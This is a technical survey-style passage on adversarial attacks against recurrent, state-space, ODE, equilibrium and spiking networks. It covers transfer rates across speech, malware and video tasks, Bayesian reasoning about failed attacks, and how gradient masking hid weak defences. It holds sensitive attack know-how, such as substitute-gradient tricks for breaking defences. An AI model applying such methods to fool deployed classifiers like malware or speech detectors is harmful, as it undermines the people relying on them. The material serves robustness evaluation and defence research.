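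They checked the formula on images of handwritten 8s and 9s and on Android malware, using linear and kernel classifiers, small feedforward networks and random forests, but no recurrent networks. On the digits, the cosine between the surrogate's and target's gradients correlated with the ratio of the errors caused by transferred and direct attacks. The derivation doesn't depend on the architecture, since an unrolled recurrent network has a gradient like any other, but it assumes the loss is nearly linear over the length of the perturbation. The loss of a network that applies the same matrix dozens of times may well curve more sharply than that of a small digit classifier.

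The formula also fails when the target's gradient is useless. For a saturated network with a gradient of exactly zero, it predicts that no perturbation will have any effect, yet a transferred one can still move the input across the decision boundary. Random forests have no usable gradient at all, because they are built from yes-or-no thresholds, but transferred perturbations still fooled them on the digits. One tree tested whether a pixel was brighter than 0.002, and the attack raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028.

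Transfer also depends on the kind of attack. Demontis and colleagues used perturbations that push the surrogate as far into error as the perturbation budget allows, because these transfer better than the smallest perturbations that cause an error. The standard Carlini-Wagner attack tends to stop just past the surrogate's decision boundary, so a target whose boundary lies slightly further away will still give the original label. Demontis and colleagues also found that attacks built on simpler, more strongly regularised surrogates transferred better on average. A complex surrogate has a more uneven loss, and the attack can settle in a dip or peak that no other network shares.

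### Removing parts of a speech recogniser

Targeted attacks on speech recognisers have transferred particularly poorly. In 2022, Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues tried to find out why by changing one part of a recogniser at a time (*Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*).

Their control was a small recogniser for the spoken digits one to nine, with about 250,000 weights. It cuts a one-second recording into short overlapping frames and summarises each one with a fixed set of filters (mel-frequency cepstral coefficients, or MFCC). A network with a convolutional layer and a plain RNN then assigns a character to every frame, and the system merges repeated characters into a word. For each setting they trained five copies with the same architecture, data and random seed. The control copies agreed 92% of the time, so training still produced slightly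 different networks.

The attack made one copy output a chosen wrong word, for example "two" instead of "one". It minimised the squared length of the perturbation plus the loss for the chosen word, ran for 500 iterations, and saved a version every 50. Abdullah and colleagues kept only versions with a confidence above 0.99 and tested them on the other four copies. A transfer counted as a success only if the receiving copy also output the chosen word. They report 4,050 adversarial samples. If that total counts all ten saved versions of each attack, it comes from about 405 separate searches, and versions from the same search are far from independent.

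| Change to the control | Targeted transfer |
|---|---|
| None | 42% |
| Images of digits, read as one long line of pixels, instead of audio | 19% |
| Trained layers instead of the MFCC | 60% |
| A convolutional layer instead of the RNN | 88% |
| One label per recording instead of one character per frame | 99% |
| 30 possible words instead of 9 | 19% |
| Four words per recording instead of one | 4% |

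Abdullah and colleagues conclude that the RNN limits transfer. The transfer rate was 42% from one RNN to another and 88% from one convolutional network to another, although the two kinds of recogniser had nearly the same accuracy (95% and 94%) and a similar number of weights. However, the researchers changed the surrogates and the targets together, so neither figure measures transfer from a convolutional network to a recurrent one, which an attacker with a feedforward surrogate would rely on.

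In terms of the formula, the RNN copies could have had smaller gradients relative to the rise needed, or gradients that pointed in more different directions. The first would make them harder to fool. The second would only make them poor surrogates for one another. Crossing the two groups would help, because the cosine is the same in both directions:

$$\frac{\Delta\ell_{A \to B}}{\Delta\ell_{B \to A}} \approx \frac{\|g_B\|}{\|g_A\|}$$

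If the perturbations have equal length, any difference between the two directions of transfer comes from the size of the target networks' gradients, not from how closely the gradients align, at least while the losses are close to linear.

The perturbations differed in length. The attack penalised long perturbations but set no upper limit, so the transfer rates don't correspond to any fixed perturbation budget. If the convolutional networks needed longer perturbations to reach 99% confidence, that could explain part of their higher transfer rate.

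### Recurrence and sequence outputs

The 99% row is the most informative in the table. The networks in that row kept the RNN and changed only the output, from a character for every frame to one label for the whole recording. Recurrence alone therefore doesn't block transfer, even when the attacker needs one particular wrong answer. Abdullah and colleagues also point out that targeted attacks transfer between speaker-recognition systems, which process audio similarly but output an identity instead of text.

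Replacing either the RNN or the sequence output almost removes the barrier to transfer, so the combination of the two seems to cause most of it. One possible reason is that a change made to produce one character also alters the hidden state behind all the later characters, through the surrogate's own recurrent weights. With a single label, the perturbation only has to push one final answer in roughly the right direction. The experiment doesn't test this explanation.

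Scoring whole words instead of letters may also exaggerate the differences. The English names of the digits one to nine have four letters on average. If each letter transferred independently, a success rate of 81% per letter would give about 42% per word, and 97% per letter would give about 88%. Similarly, if four words each transferred independently 42% of the time, all four would come out right in about 3% of cases, close to the 4% that Abdullah and colleagues measured. Longer sequences may therefore resist transfer only because the attacker has more to get right. This is only a rough check, because letters and words in a real recogniser are not independent.

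Abdullah and colleagues first tried the same study on DeepSpeech, the recurrent recogniser from the voice-camouflage experiments. Transfer was 0% whatever they removed or changed, which they attributed to the size of the model and of its training data. They then trained several large wav2letter recognisers, which are convolutional and have no RNN. None of the adversarial samples transferred between those either. The lack of transfer on DeepSpeech is therefore poor evidence about recurrence, because large feedforward recognisers gave the same result.

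They expected LSTMs and GRUs to transfer even worse than the plain RNN, because these have more weights and complex models tend to transfer badly. They didn't test this. The gates could instead improve transfer, because the LSTM's cell state gives a change at one step a more direct path to later steps.

*SoK* (2021), a review of attacks on speech recognition with experiments of its own, suggests instead that the perturbations in earlier failed transfers may have been fitted too closely to DeepSpeech, and that making a perturbation robust may matter more than using a model similar to the target. Its main example is CommanderSong, an attack that used a model of random noise during crafting and then transferred from the Kaldi recogniser to iFlytek's. The failures would then be a weakness of the attack, which is compatible with the ablation, since an attack could overfit more easily to a recurrent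 network with a sequence output than to a convolutional one.

### Where transfer works

Outside speech recognition, perturbations have transferred between recurrent and feedforward networks in both directions. Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues (2017), in *Generic Black-Box End-to-End Attack Against State of the Art API Call Based...*, used a GRU surrogate to disguise malware from classifiers that read the sequence of requests a program makes to the operating system. The disguise worked on 93% to 100% of samples for eight recurrent targets, and nearly as well for two feedforward networks. The attack checked the target's own label along the way and stopped when it changed, so these rates don't measure transfer alone. Random changes fooled the fully connected network about half the time.

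In *Sparse Adversarial Video Attacks with Spatial Transformations*, Mu, Soriano Marcolino and colleagues (2021) attacked networks that recognise human actions in video. Their method adds noise to a few frames and slightly warps them. In the transfer test, it altered seven of the 40 frames. The recurrent targets were an LSTM, a GRU and a plain RNN. The feedforward targets were Inception-v3, which processes single frames, and I3D, which applies convolutions across time.

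One sentence in the paper describes the rows of the results table as the networks used to craft the perturbations, but the discussion only makes sense if the rows are the target networks. For example, according to the discussion, the plain RNN is the easiest network to fool and I3D the hardest, and perturbations transfer better from convolutional to recurrent networks than the other way. The figures below follow the discussion. If that sentence is right instead, the direction of every transfer result is reversed, and the recurrent networks are the resistant ones.

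Belkhouja and Doppa (2022), in *Adversarial Framework with Certified Robustness for Time-Series Domain via Statistical Features*, crafted targeted attacks on a convolutional network and tried them on an LSTM and a GRU. Their method applies a polynomial to the series instead of adding a small perturbation, and it keeps statistics such as the mean and standard deviation close to their original values. They used nine datasets, mostly of sensor readings and simulated curves.

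| Study | Crafted on | Tried on | Task | Targeted? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdullah and colleagues | Plain RNN | Same design | Spoken digits, a character per frame | Yes | 42% |
| Abdullah and colleagues | Plain RNN | Same design | Spoken digits, one label | Yes | 99% |
| Rosenberg and colleagues | GRU | Eight recurrent networks | Malware, two labels | Same thing with two labels | 93% to 100% |
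| Rosenberg and colleagues | GRU | Fully connected, convolutional | Malware, two labels | Same thing with two labels | 96%, 100% |
| Rosenberg and colleagues | GRU | Linear classifiers, boosted trees | Malware, two labels | Same thing with two labels | 70% to 71% |
| Mu and colleagues | LSTM or GRU | The other of the two | Actions in video | No | 85% |
| Mu and colleagues | LSTM or GRU | Plain RNN | Actions in video | No | 100% |
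| Mu and colleagues | Plain RNN | LSTM, GRU | Actions in video | No | 41%, 56% |
| Mu and colleagues | Inception-v3 or I3D | LSTM, GRU | Actions in video | No | 50% to 55% |
| Mu and colleagues | Inception-v3 or I3D | Plain RNN | Actions in video | No | 64% to 82% |
| Mu and colleagues | Recurrent networks | Inception-v3 or I3D | Actions in video | No | 9% to 31% |
| Belkhouja and Doppa | Convolutional | LSTM | Time series | Yes | 6% to 89% |
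| Belkhouja and Doppa | Convolutional | GRU | Time series | Yes | 6% to 87% |

All of these targets except the first give a single label per input, the condition under which Abdullah and colleagues saw a rate of 99%. That may be the main reason the rates are mostly much higher than those for speech recognisers with sequence outputs.

The video results also show how a weak target inflates the transfer rate. Every video crafted on the LSTM or the GRU fooled the plain RNN, but the plain RNN's accuracy was only 65%, compared with 73% for the GRU, so it might have misclassified some of those videos anyway. Videos crafted on the plain RNN fooled the LSTM only 41% of the time. Since the cosine is the same in both directions, this gap suggests that the plain RNN was more sensitive than the LSTM, although Mu and colleagues didn't hold the size of the perturbations equal. The gap would also fit the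 expectation that gated networks resist transfer better than plain ones, but the plain RNN's lower accuracy could explain it just as well.

The three recurrent networks all take as input features that Inception-v3 extracted from the frames. A perturbation that corrupts those features can fool all three networks, however their recurrent layers process them. The 85% transfer rate between LSTM and GRU therefore doesn't isolate transfer between two recurrent networks from the effect of their shared feature extractor.

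Direct attacks ranked the video networks differently. With a single frame altered, the attack fooled the LSTM on 57% of videos in one dataset, Inception-v3 on 70% and I3D on almost all, which led Mu and colleagues to call the LSTM the most robust of the three. On a second dataset, the same kind of attack fooled the LSTM every time and Inception-v3 on 75% of videos. On the first dataset, altering four frames raised the attack's success rate against the LSTM to 94%. The LSTM's apparent robustness was therefore limited to one dataset and one altered frame.

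For the time series, the meaning of a targeted success rate depends heavily on the number of labels. The dataset with the lowest rates, recordings of handwritten characters, has 20 labels. If every transferred series had changed the LSTM's label to a random wrong one, about 5% would have hit the chosen label by chance. The actual rate was 5.7%, so the LSTM could have changed its label nearly every time or only seldom. On a dataset with three labels, the same assumption would give 50%, and the LSTM's rate was 39%. The highest rate, 89%, was also on a dataset with three labels but is well above 50%. Belkhouja and Doppa report that success approached 80% on most datasets when any wrong label counted.

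Belkhouja and Doppa's results are much better than Wang and colleagues' transfer results on LSTMs. But the two studies used different data, and a polynomial can change a series far more than a small additive perturbation can, so this comparison doesn't show which kind of surrogate is better. Belkhouja and Doppa chose their method partly because they think ordinary norms measure the similarity of time series poorly. For the same reason, their rates can't be converted into an $L_2$ or $L_\infty$ bound without knowing how far each series moved.

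### Untargeted transfer between speech recognisers

The speech ablation counted an attack as successful only if the recogniser output the attacker's chosen word. A perturbation that turned "one" into "five" when the attacker wanted "two" would count as a failure, although it changed the recogniser's decision. The robustness radius allows any wrong output, so an estimate of it should count that perturbation as a success.

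*Houdini* (2017) reports an early example of untargeted transfer, in which adversarial recordings crafted on a model based on DeepSpeech 2 were played to the Google Voice application on an Android phone. Google Voice transcribed the original recordings almost perfectly but largely failed on the adversarial ones. The paper gives only a handful of examples and no success rate, though a commercial recogniser of unknown design is difficult to attack.

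Olivier and Raj (2022), in *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks*, measured both kinds of transfer on read English speech. They tested LSTM and transformer versions of two designs, an encoder alone and the same encoder with a decoder. (A transformer is a feedforward network that lets every position in a sequence attend to the others.) They also tested wav2vec 2.0, a transformer that learns from unlabelled speech before it is trained on transcripts.

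The untargeted attack was PGD with a perturbation 25 decibels below the speech, which means its $L_2$ norm was about 5.6% of the speech's. The targeted attack was Carlini-Wagner. The last column of the table compares the output with the attacker's sentence, so zero would mean the attack succeeded perfectly, and values near 100% mean it failed to transfer.

| Crafted on | Tried on | Word errors, clean | Word errors, untargeted | Distance from attacker's sentence |
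|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM encoder | LSTM with decoder | 5% | 121% | 86% |
| Transformer encoder | LSTM with decoder | 5% | 14% | 96% |
| LSTM encoder | Transformer with decoder | 4% | 34% | 108% |
| wav2vec 2.0, trained on 960 hours | wav2vec 2.0, trained on 100 hours | 6% | 80% | 48% |
| wav2vec 2.0, trained on 100 hours | wav2vec 2.0, trained on 960 hours | 4% | 84% | 61% |
| wav2vec 2.0, trained on 960 hours | Larger wav2vec 2.0 | 3% | 46% | 91% |
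| Larger wav2vec 2.0 | wav2vec 2.0, trained on 960 hours | 4% | 37% | 63% |

In the first row, the untargeted attack destroyed the transcript, while the targeted attack barely moved it toward the attacker's sentence. A study that measured only targeted success would have recorded a near-total failure. However, the surrogate and target share an encoder with the same weights, so the surrogate contains most of the target and this is nearly a direct attack.

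Transfer between architectures, shown in the second and third rows, is weaker in both directions. The LSTM surrogate did more damage to the transformer than the transformer surrogate did to the LSTM. This does not necessarily mean that the LSTM is less sensitive, because the two rows don't swap the same two networks. Each surrogate is an encoder, while each target also has a decoder, so the cosines can differ between the rows.

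Targeted transfer partly succeeded only between versions of wav2vec 2.0. Olivier and Raj attribute this to the model's pretraining. The two standard versions start from the same pretrained weights, which should align their gradients. But shared weights can't be the whole explanation, because some targeted transfer also occurred from the larger model to the standard one, and those two have different architectures and starting weights.

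In a further test, Olivier and Raj applied one set of perturbations to all the targets. They crafted the perturbations on the pretrained part of wav2vec 2.0 alone, without transcripts, and set them 20 decibels below the speech. The word error rates of the two LSTM recognisers rose from 5% and 6% to 23%, while those of the two ordinary transformers rose from 4% to 8% and from 6% to 13%. Perturbations built on a feedforward surrogate thus raised the error rates of the recurrent targets more than those of the feedforward ones. The test did not include a comparison with random noise at the same level, so the LSTMs may simply cope less well with noise.

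Olivier and Raj also attacked every recogniser directly. PGD damaged the LSTMs more than the transformers, but the targeted Carlini-Wagner attack did the opposite. It always succeeded on the transformers, with noise whose $L_2$ norm was about 1% of the speech's. On the LSTM with a decoder, it succeeded only 66% of the time, with noise of about 20%. They had no explanation for this difference. Given these results, poor targeted transfer to an LSTM could partly reflect a real difficulty in making it output a chosen sentence, even though it is easy to make the same network output nonsense.

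### State-space models and other newer recurrent networks

Most of these experiments used plain RNNs, LSTMs and GRUs, but several newer designs also carry a state from one step to the next. Mamba is the best-known state-space model. In a single layer, its state follows

$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t$$

where the layer computes $A_t$ and $B_t$ from the current input. The old state enters linearly, without a tanh around it, and $A_t$ scales each coordinate by a number between 0 and 1. RWKV uses a similar recurrence with learned decay. xLSTM, an extension of the LSTM, has one kind of cell that works along these lines and another that feeds the previous hidden state back into the gates, as an LSTM does.

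In such a layer, the derivative of a later state with respect to an earlier one is the product of the matrices $A_t$. This product can shrink if the matrices reduce the earlier state's contribution, but there is no tanh between steps to saturate and make it vanish. That removes one reason a surrogate's gradients might differ from a target's. When several such layers are stacked, the nonlinear functions between them can still saturate.

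If $A_t$ and $B_t$ are fixed, as in earlier state-space models, the layer computes the same function as a long convolution along the sequence. It is then both recurrent and convolutional, and would belong on both sides of Abdullah and colleagues' comparison. If the low transfer between their RNNs comes from repeated passes through a recurrent matrix and a tanh, state-space models should behave more like the convolutional networks, with transfer rates nearer 88% than 42%. This prediction is less certain for Mamba, because its coefficients depend on the input.

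*Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (2026) tests how well attacks transfer to convolutional networks, transformers and two state-space models based on Mamba (ViM and MambaVision). ViM cuts an image into patches and reads them as a sequence, while MambaVision combines Mamba layers with convolution and attention. The paper's attack, ASA, produced images that transferred to all of these families more reliably than those of other query-based attacks, so carrying a state evidently didn't prevent attacks from transferring to the Mamba networks.

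That agrees with the older results for classifiers that give one label per input. It is weaker evidence about small perturbations, because ASA looks for natural-looking image transformations rather than adding noise within a fixed norm. The test also leaves out RWKV and xLSTM, and its target models don't produce a sequence of outputs. When plain RNNs did produce sequences, targeted transfer between them fell to 42% for one word and 4% for four. Abdullah and colleagues' digit recogniser is small enough to retrain with a Mamba, RWKV or xLSTM layer in place of the RNN. Testing each version's perturbations on all the others, at equal lengths, would also supply the comparison between convolutional and recurrent networks that the original study lacks.

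## Does a failed attack show that the network is robust?

Suppose that PGD searches around one sequence, within a budget of $\epsilon$, and finds no adversarial input. It is tempting to conclude that the recurrent network is robust there. Written out, the reasoning is:

1. The attack usually finds a perturbation when one exists within the budget.
2. It ran properly on this network.
3. It found nothing at this input.
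4. So the network is probably robust at this input, and $r(x) > \epsilon$.

A failed attack gives no bound on the radius. That doesn't refute this argument, because its conclusion is only that the network is probably robust. How probable this is depends on the first two premises.

The conclusion also covers only the perturbations that the attack could try. *RNN-Guard* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2023) proves that a network can withstand every change to a single step and still be vulnerable to changes at several steps. For example, changing any one step by 0.5 doesn't flip the label of the linear network $s_t = 0.9\,s_{t-1} + x_t$, but changing all 50 steps by 0.11 does.

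### The case for trusting a failure

Researchers routinely measure the robustness of feedforward networks by attacking them. *Robust Spiking Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes two versions of PGD as standard benchmarks for this purpose. One restarts from several points, and the other, Auto-PGD, adjusts its own step size.

There is direct evidence for the first premise on small image classifiers. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (2023) compared a pool of strong attacks with MIPVerify, a program that computes the exact distance to the nearest adversarial input. The pool overestimated this distance by an average of 4.09% on MNIST and 2.21% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs. If such a pool finds no adversarial input within a budget on one of these networks, the nearest one is probably either outside the budget or only slightly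 inside it.

Some robustness claims based on failed attacks have also lasted. In adversarial training, a network learns from adversarial inputs that PGD generates during training. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, attacked the version by Mądry and colleagues but could not reduce its accuracy below the claimed level. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, still counted adversarial training and its variants as the only empirical defence that nobody had circumvented.

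An attack on a recurrent network can also fail because the network really is robust to it. In the linear network above, the effect of the first input fades so much over time that flipping the label through that input alone takes a change of about 175. An attack that can change only that input, and by at most 100, therefore fails.

### How much a failure should change the estimate

Let $p$ be the probability, before the attack, that the network is robust at this input and budget. Let $s$ be the probability that the attack succeeds on a vulnerable input. If the network is robust, the attack always fails. If it is vulnerable, the attack fails with probability $1-s$. By Bayes' rule,

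$$P(\text{robust} \mid \text{failure}) = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)(1-s)}$$

| Attack's success on vulnerable inputs, $s$ | Robust after a failure, if $p = 0.3$ | Robust after a failure, if $p = 0.05$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.21 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.84 |

A failure multiplies the odds of robustness by $1/(1-s)$, which is 20 for an attack with $s = 0.95$ but only 1.25 for one with $s = 0.2$. A failure therefore never lowers the odds of robustness, but it barely raises them when $s$ is small. FGSM on Brendel and Bethge's saturated network is an extreme case. The original attack succeeded on about 1% of the vulnerable images, judging by how far accuracy fell once they repaired the gradient.

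The last column matters for ordinary recurrent networks because most of them were not trained to resist attack. If similar networks are nearly always vulnerable at a given budget, $p$ should be low, and even after a very good attack fails, the odds that the network is robust are only about even.

The attack's overall success rate is $(1-p)s$, which does not determine either $p$ or $s$. If an attack succeeds on 90% of a test set, $s$ is at least 0.9 and $p$ is at most 0.1, but the remaining 10% of inputs could all be robust or all be misses.

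A second attack can show that some of the inputs on which the first attack failed are vulnerable. When Chang and colleagues attacked Emo18 on Italian speech, PGD failed on 32.22% of the clips, but the successes of their second attack, a generator, show that at most 21.50% were robust. So at most 21.50/32.22, or 67%, of the clips on which PGD failed were robust. The true share could be much lower, since the generator may have missed some vulnerable clips too.

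HopSkipJump apparently fooled Wang and colleagues' LSTM on every series in the bone-outline dataset, so the share of series on which the network was robust was close to zero. PGD missed at least 53 of the same 229 series. Its success rate on vulnerable series, $s$, was therefore at most 0.77, and its failures were not evidence of robustness.

These two cases show why a value of $s$ measured on feedforward image classifiers can't be assumed to hold for recurrent networks. The value depends on the attack, the network and the budget. On a recurrent network, vanishing gradients or a loss that bends sharply over a long sequence can lower $s$, and the size of the effect has to be measured on that network.

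### Several failures with one cause

If attacks failed independently, running more of them would solve the problem. Ten independent attacks with $s = 0.2$ would all miss a vulnerable input with probability $0.8^{10}$, or 0.11. Ten failures would then raise the probability of robustness from $p = 0.3$ to 0.80.

But suppose that the gradient is useless on three quarters of the vulnerable inputs, and that each attack succeeds 80% of the time on the rest. Each attack still has $s = 0.2$. One failure raises the probability to 0.35, but ten failures, or even a thousand, raise it only to 0.36, because later attacks fail on the same inputs as the first.

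Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, warn that close relatives of PGD are unlikely to give very different results from PGD itself, and recommend adding attacks with a different strategy. One defence they studied combined several deliberately diverse classifiers and initially had 48% accuracy under attack. Tripling PGD's step size cut this to 26%, running 250 iterations cut it to 10%, and running the attack three times per image cut it to 7%. They then switched to an attack that starts from a badly distorted, misclassified image and moves along the decision boundary towards the original. After a few repetitions of this attack, accuracy was 0%.

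Most of that fall came from running PGD with better settings. The original attack failed partly because its settings were poor and partly because some images are hard for any search that starts near the original image.

When attacks differ, Athalye and colleagues recommend counting an input as robust only if every attack fails on it. Reporting only the most successful single attack would miss inputs that other attacks break.

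### Gradient masking and adaptive attacks

The second premise, that the attack ran properly, has often been false. Athalye and colleagues examined all nine defences presented at ICLR 2018, a machine learning conference, that claimed robustness to attackers with full access to the network but offered no proof. Seven depended on what they call obfuscated gradients, a kind of gradient masking that results from a defence's design. They broke six of the seven completely. Their attack on the other, which cleans images with a generative network, succeeded on 45% of images.

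They sort the causes into three kinds. A gradient may be missing or wrong because some operation has no useful derivative. It may be random because the defence is random. Or it may vanish or explode because the defence runs a network repeatedly, feeding each output back in as the next input, which makes the unrolled computation extremely deep. This last description fits any recurrent network, even one not meant as a defence.

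PixelDefend is the closest of the nine to that case. It uses a generative model to make an image more probable before classifying it, and its inventors claimed 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against changes of up to 0.031 per pixel. They dismissed an attack through the whole unrolled process because its gradients would vanish and it would take too much computation. Gong and Poellabauer raised the same objection about gradients for recurrent networks, and Wang and colleagues raised the one about computation.

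Athalye and colleagues avoided both difficulties. They ran PixelDefend normally in the forward direction but computed gradients as if it returned its input unchanged, which is approximately true because the cleaned image is close to the original. Even with these approximate gradients, the attack reduced accuracy to 9%.

An attacker could try something similar on a saturated recurrent network by leaving the forward pass unchanged and using the slope of a gentler tanh in the backward pass. Unlike lowering the gain in both passes, this would leave the network's memory intact. It would still need testing, because the larger slopes at saturated units could make the gradient explode over many steps.

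By 2020, nearly all new defences came with an adaptive attack, designed by the defence's inventors to break it. Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen of these defences and lowered the accuracy of every one below the published figure. They chose the thirteen to illustrate different ideas, so the sample isn't random, but they didn't select by outcome. The successful attacks used existing techniques and were usually simpler than those in the original papers.

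One of the thirteen defenses that Tramèr and colleagues examined operates on sequences. It detects adversarial speech by transcribing the first part of a recording separately and comparing the result with the start of the full transcript. Its inventors tried three adaptive attacks, one of them almost exactly what Tramèr and colleagues would have tried. But that attack sometimes failed even with no limit on the noise it could add. Unlimited noise could have drowned out the speech entirely, so the attack itself had to be flawed.

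Tramèr and colleagues wrote their own version of the attack from the paper's description, and it succeeded every time. The median change it needed was 46 units on a scale of 65,536, compared with 41 for a recogniser with no detector. They never found out what had gone wrong in the original attack, because its code wasn't public.

This history may overstate the problem for ordinary recurrent networks. Defences are designed to make attacks fail, and some interfere with gradients on purpose. An ordinary LSTM is not designed to resist attacks, so its gradients may well be more useful to an attacker, but there is also less reason to expect it to be robust.

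### Neural ODEs

Two kinds of image classifier repeatedly update a state, as an RNN does, although they receive the whole image at once. A neural ODE defines its state by a differential equation, and a numerical solver updates the state in steps. With fixed steps, a neural ODE is much like an ordinary network with one layer per step. An adaptive solver chooses the size of each step as it goes.

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized NeuralODEs Might be from Obfuscated Gradients*, designed such a block to be stable and put it in the first layer of a classifier, which they call SOBlock. They trained it normally on CIFAR-10 and compared it with an adversarially trained network, allowing changes of up to 0.031 per pixel. The table gives the accuracy of both networks. SPSA, in the last column, estimates slopes by querying the network instead of differentiating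 it.

| Network | No attack | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 1,000 steps | Carlini-Wagner | SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOBlock | 91.57% | 62.35% | 55.43% | 0% | 11.68% |
| Adversarially trained ResNet10 | 76.29% | 45.24% | 44.70% | 39.77% | 65.97% |

PGD alone would make SOBlock look more robust than the adversarially trained network. SPSA uses less information than PGD, so it should do worse, and it does on the adversarially trained network. But it does far better than PGD on SOBlock, so PGD missed many perturbations within its budget that fool the network.

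Huang and colleagues attribute the failure to the adaptive solver, whose step sizes change with the input and so disturb the gradient. In a larger version of the classifier, every network with an adaptive solver kept at least 45% accuracy under 1,000 steps of PGD, while those with fixed steps fell to 0%. But the solver can't be the whole explanation, because the Carlini-Wagner attack differentiates through the same adaptive solver and succeeded on every image. That attack uses raw scores where PGD used the cross-entropy, so the choice of loss probably contributed, as it did for the ballot classifiers.

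Huang and colleagues also had a theoretical reason to expect robustness. They prove that a small enough change to the block's input has only a small effect at all later times. The theorem doesn't specify how small the change must be, and the Carlini-Wagner result means that 0.031 was too large for the classifier as a whole. Such a theorem could easily lead someone to choose too high a value of $p$.

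### Deep equilibrium models

A deep equilibrium model applies one layer over and over,

$$z_n = f(z_{n-1};\, x)$$

until the state stops changing, and classifies the image from that final state. It is in effect an RNN that reads the same input at every step. As *How Robust Are Energy-Based Models Trained With Equilibrium Propagation?* (2024) recounts, researchers expected these models to be robust because the final state attracts nearby states, but experiments showed otherwise.

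In *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Equilibrium Models*, Yang, Pang and Liu (2023) adversarially trained a deep equilibrium model on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255. Its accuracy was 78.24% without an attack and rose slightly under PGD, to 79.97% with ten steps and 80.10% with a thousand.

The original PGD attack failed because of its gradient. The usual formula assumes that the state has settled, but the solver stopped after eight iterations, when applying the layer once more would still have changed the state by over 75% of its size. When Yang and colleagues unrolled the layer from the final state and differentiated that computation, PGD reduced accuracy to 37.07%. Square Attack, which only queries the network, reduced it to 5.95%. At least 72% of the images were therefore vulnerable, and the original PGD had found almost none of them.

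The same kind of attack reduced the accuracy of a deep equilibrium model with ordinary training from 92.53% to zero. PGD's $s$ was therefore 1 on this network and close to 0 on another with the same architecture. Testing an attack on an LSTM with ordinary training would not guarantee that it works on an LSTM trained differently.

Some of the apparent robustness was real. Another adversarially trained model, whose state did settle, kept 47.12% accuracy when it averaged its intermediate states before classifying, under the strongest attack Yang and colleagues could build. That is close to the 48.51% reported for a feedforward network of similar size, which suggests that the robustness came from adversarial training and that the iteration added little.

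### Spiking networks and current practice

The most active recent work on this problem in networks with a state concerns spiking networks. Their units accumulate input over time and emit a spike when the total crosses a threshold. The derivative of a threshold is zero almost everywhere, so training replaces it with a smooth stand-in. (The usual name for this is a surrogate gradient, but it has nothing to do with the surrogate networks in transfer attacks.)

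An attack on a spiking network therefore depends on its stand-in. *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2025) warns that the common practice of reusing the training stand-in can produce weak attacks and a false sense of security. It tries several stand-ins until one succeeds, and also runs Square Attack, which needs no gradient, as a check. This addresses the shared cause, since a bad stand-in would spoil every gradient attack that used it.

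*Quantifying How Training Gradient Sparsity Affect Spiking Neural Network Accuracy And Robustness* (2025) argues that some of this robustness is real. It found that the spiking network SEW-ResNet, with no defence, resisted attacks about as well as several leading defences, while the similar Spiking-ResNet did not. It attributes this to SEW-ResNet having few nonzero input gradients, because earlier theory links the number of nonzero entries in the gradient to how much more effective an adversarial perturbation is than a random one.

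The paper also checked the size of the gradients to rule out gradient masking. This check would detect vanished gradients, but a large gradient can still point in the wrong direction, especially if it comes from a surrogate. An attack that only queries the network, without using gradients, would be a stronger test.

Practice has changed only partly. According to *Controllable Stochastic Quantization Encoding for Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks* (2026), the most common attacks on spiking networks are still FGSM, PGD and their variants. The two benchmarks that *Robust Spiking Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* calls standard are forms of PGD. Restarts and better step sizes help with the first premise, but if the gradient is wrong, all of these attacks are likely to fail.

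### When a transferred perturbation fails

Inferring that the target is robust from a failed transfer attack requires a different first premise, namely that a perturbation crafted on the surrogate usually works on a vulnerable target. This premise is much less plausible, because the surrogate's gradients may be poorly aligned with the target's.

In speech experiments by Abdullah and colleagues, targeted perturbations transferred between copies of their small recurrent recogniser 42% of the time. If every copy was vulnerable, $s$ was 0.42, and one failed transfer would raise a prior of 0.30 to only 0.42. Between copies of DeepSpeech the rate was 0%, so a failure there would leave the estimate at 0.30. Trying more perturbations from the same surrogate would add little, since they would share its faults.

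Successful transfers are more useful because they can reveal that a direct attack is weak. Another of the nine defences from 2018, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel value with a string of zeros and ones. An adversarially trained network using this encoding had 80% accuracy under the inventors' direct attack but 67% under perturbations from a different network. An attacker with full access could have used those perturbations too, so the direct attack was not the best available. Athalye and colleagues' repaired attack reduced the accuracy to 30%.

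### Estimating the attack's power

A defender of the argument can estimate $s$ by running the attack on inputs where an adversarial perturbation is known to exist. The easiest such inputs to find are those that another attack has already broken. However, if both attacks rely on the same gradient, these inputs will tend to be easy for the attack being tested, and the estimate will be too high.

Zimmermann and colleagues avoid this by testing the attack where adversarial perturbations are known to exist. For each test input, they sample some points well inside the budget and one or more on its edge. They replace only the classifier's last layer with a new linear layer trained to separate the inner points from the edge points. If the separation is perfect, each edge point is an adversarial input for the new classifier. They then run the original attack, and the share of inputs on which it succeeds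 estimates $s$. A random search with about the same number of queries shows whether the task was too easy.

Zimmermann and colleagues applied this test to the published evaluations of thirteen defences, and eleven of the evaluations failed. Other researchers had already broken nine of those eleven defences, and Zimmermann's team broke the other two.

The test would suit a recurrent classifier that applies a linear layer to its last hidden state. It would leave the recurrent layers unchanged, so any gradient that vanished inside them would still vanish. If an attack found all of 50 planted perturbations, we could be 95% confident that $s$ was at least 0.94 for inputs like these. With $s = 0.94$ and $p = 0.3$, the original network would be about 88% likely to be robust if the attack failed on it.

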